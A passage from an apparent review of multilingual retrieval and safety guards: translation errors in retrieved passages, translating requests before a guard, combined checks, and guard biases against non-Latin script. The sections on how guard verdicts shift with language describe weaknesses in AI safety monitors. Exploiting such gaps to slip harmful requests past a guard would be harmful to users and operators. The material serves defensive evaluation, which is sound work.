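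Translation errors can change an answer. A Finnish translation turned "to 10,000 Nazi war criminals" into "over 10,000". Having a language model polish the translations made them worse. In 214 of 1,855 cases, the polished Korean passage contained names, places or dates from the question that were not in the original passage. A sentence about the novelist Rumer Godden's death in 1998 became a statement that Gwisil Boksin, the person in the question, had died on that date.

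Moon and colleagues left each translation unchanged and attached scores for its accuracy, grammar and fluency. They prompted the model to trust original passages first and then the best translations. In Korean, this method performed 0.4 to 6.6 points better than translation without scores, but in Chinese it performed worse for three of the six models. They also prompted the model to give short answers in the user's language, which may explain part of the gain.

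Wang and colleagues object that translation-based remedies depend heavily on the translator and don't correct a biased ranking of documents. *CORAL* (2026) adds that searching a pool of all languages can return passages that match a question's topic but not its country. A question about tenants' rights in Seoul might bring up German rental law, and translating everything into English removes one clue that the passage is about another country.

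A user may also be unable to check the result. Suppose a Korean speaker who reads neither English nor Finnish gets an answer based on an English translation of a Finnish page. The answer may agree with the translation but contradict the page, and a faithfulness check that compares the answer only with the translation would miss the error too. Checking the answer against the original passage, and linking to that passage beside the translation, would address this, though the translation studies above did not test either measure.

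### Translating requests before a safety check

An operator can also translate each request into English before a guard or the model decides whether to allow it. Direct evidence that this helps is limited. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, translating requests back into English reduced tool admission for Igbo but not for Chinese. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe translating before the guard as an untested option.

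Their results suggest that translating the request into English might help some guards. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the share of verdicts that changed, after subtracting the placebo, rose from 1.5 percentage points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. In several guards, changes were most frequent when the agent's own notes repeated the request in English, which may mean that these guards treated the difference in language as an inconsistency. Translation would remove that difference, but it would not help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave the same verdicts even when it didn't see the request.

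Translating a request before a guard judges it has drawbacks similar to those of translating documents. A translator can weaken a threat or make a harmless idiom sound violent, and a user whose request is blocked can't see the wording that the guard judged. *CultureGuard* (2025), which describes a guard trained on translated data, treats a change in whether a text is safe as the most serious kind of translation error. Its developers looked for such changes by translating each text back into English and comparing the safety labels of the two English versions. An operator could use the same check on live requests, but it would miss an error that the second translation reverses.

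Checking both the original request and its translation, and blocking the request if either looks harmful, would catch more harmful requests than checking only one. If a guard misses 30% of harmful requests in the original language and 20% in translation, and the errors are independent, only 6% would pass both checks. But if each check also blocks 5% of harmless requests, the two together would block nearly 10% of them. In practice the errors will often coincide, so the real gain would be smaller, and a team would have to measure how many harmful requests the combined check misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

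The alternative is to train the guard in each language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces a multilingual guard, reports that a guard trained only on English missed far more harmful requests in translation than in English. The developers first added translations of harmful examples only. The guard then learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. They corrected this by balancing safe and harmful examples in every language. A team that tests a guard only on harmful requests would miss this fault, because the guard would score very well.

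### Showing users that sources disagree

Translating two contradictory articles into one language doesn't show which is right. *Where's Waldo?* recommends revealing conflicts that the evidence can't settle, and warns that hiding them could confine people to what is written in their own language and damage trust in the system.

An operator who uses a commercial model can't apply the fixes tested in that paper, but can ask the model to answer separately from each language's documents and then compare the answers. For the question about van Nistelrooy, the system would give both months, with a link to each article.

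This approach also has drawbacks. The system has to generate several answers, and differences in spelling or rounding could look like real conflicts. Showing two versions side by side can also make an obvious error seem as credible as a well-sourced fact. If one article is out of date, the better answer is the newer figure with a note about the older one.

The case for disclosure is strong when the sources are of similar quality and their disagreement would matter to the user, as when they give different doses of a medicine or different filing deadlines. The effect of disclosure on users is still unknown, and *Where's Waldo?* lists user comprehension and trust as a topic for future research. Operators can already measure how often the system's answers disagree across two languages by asking it a sample of logged questions in both, which requires no reference answers.
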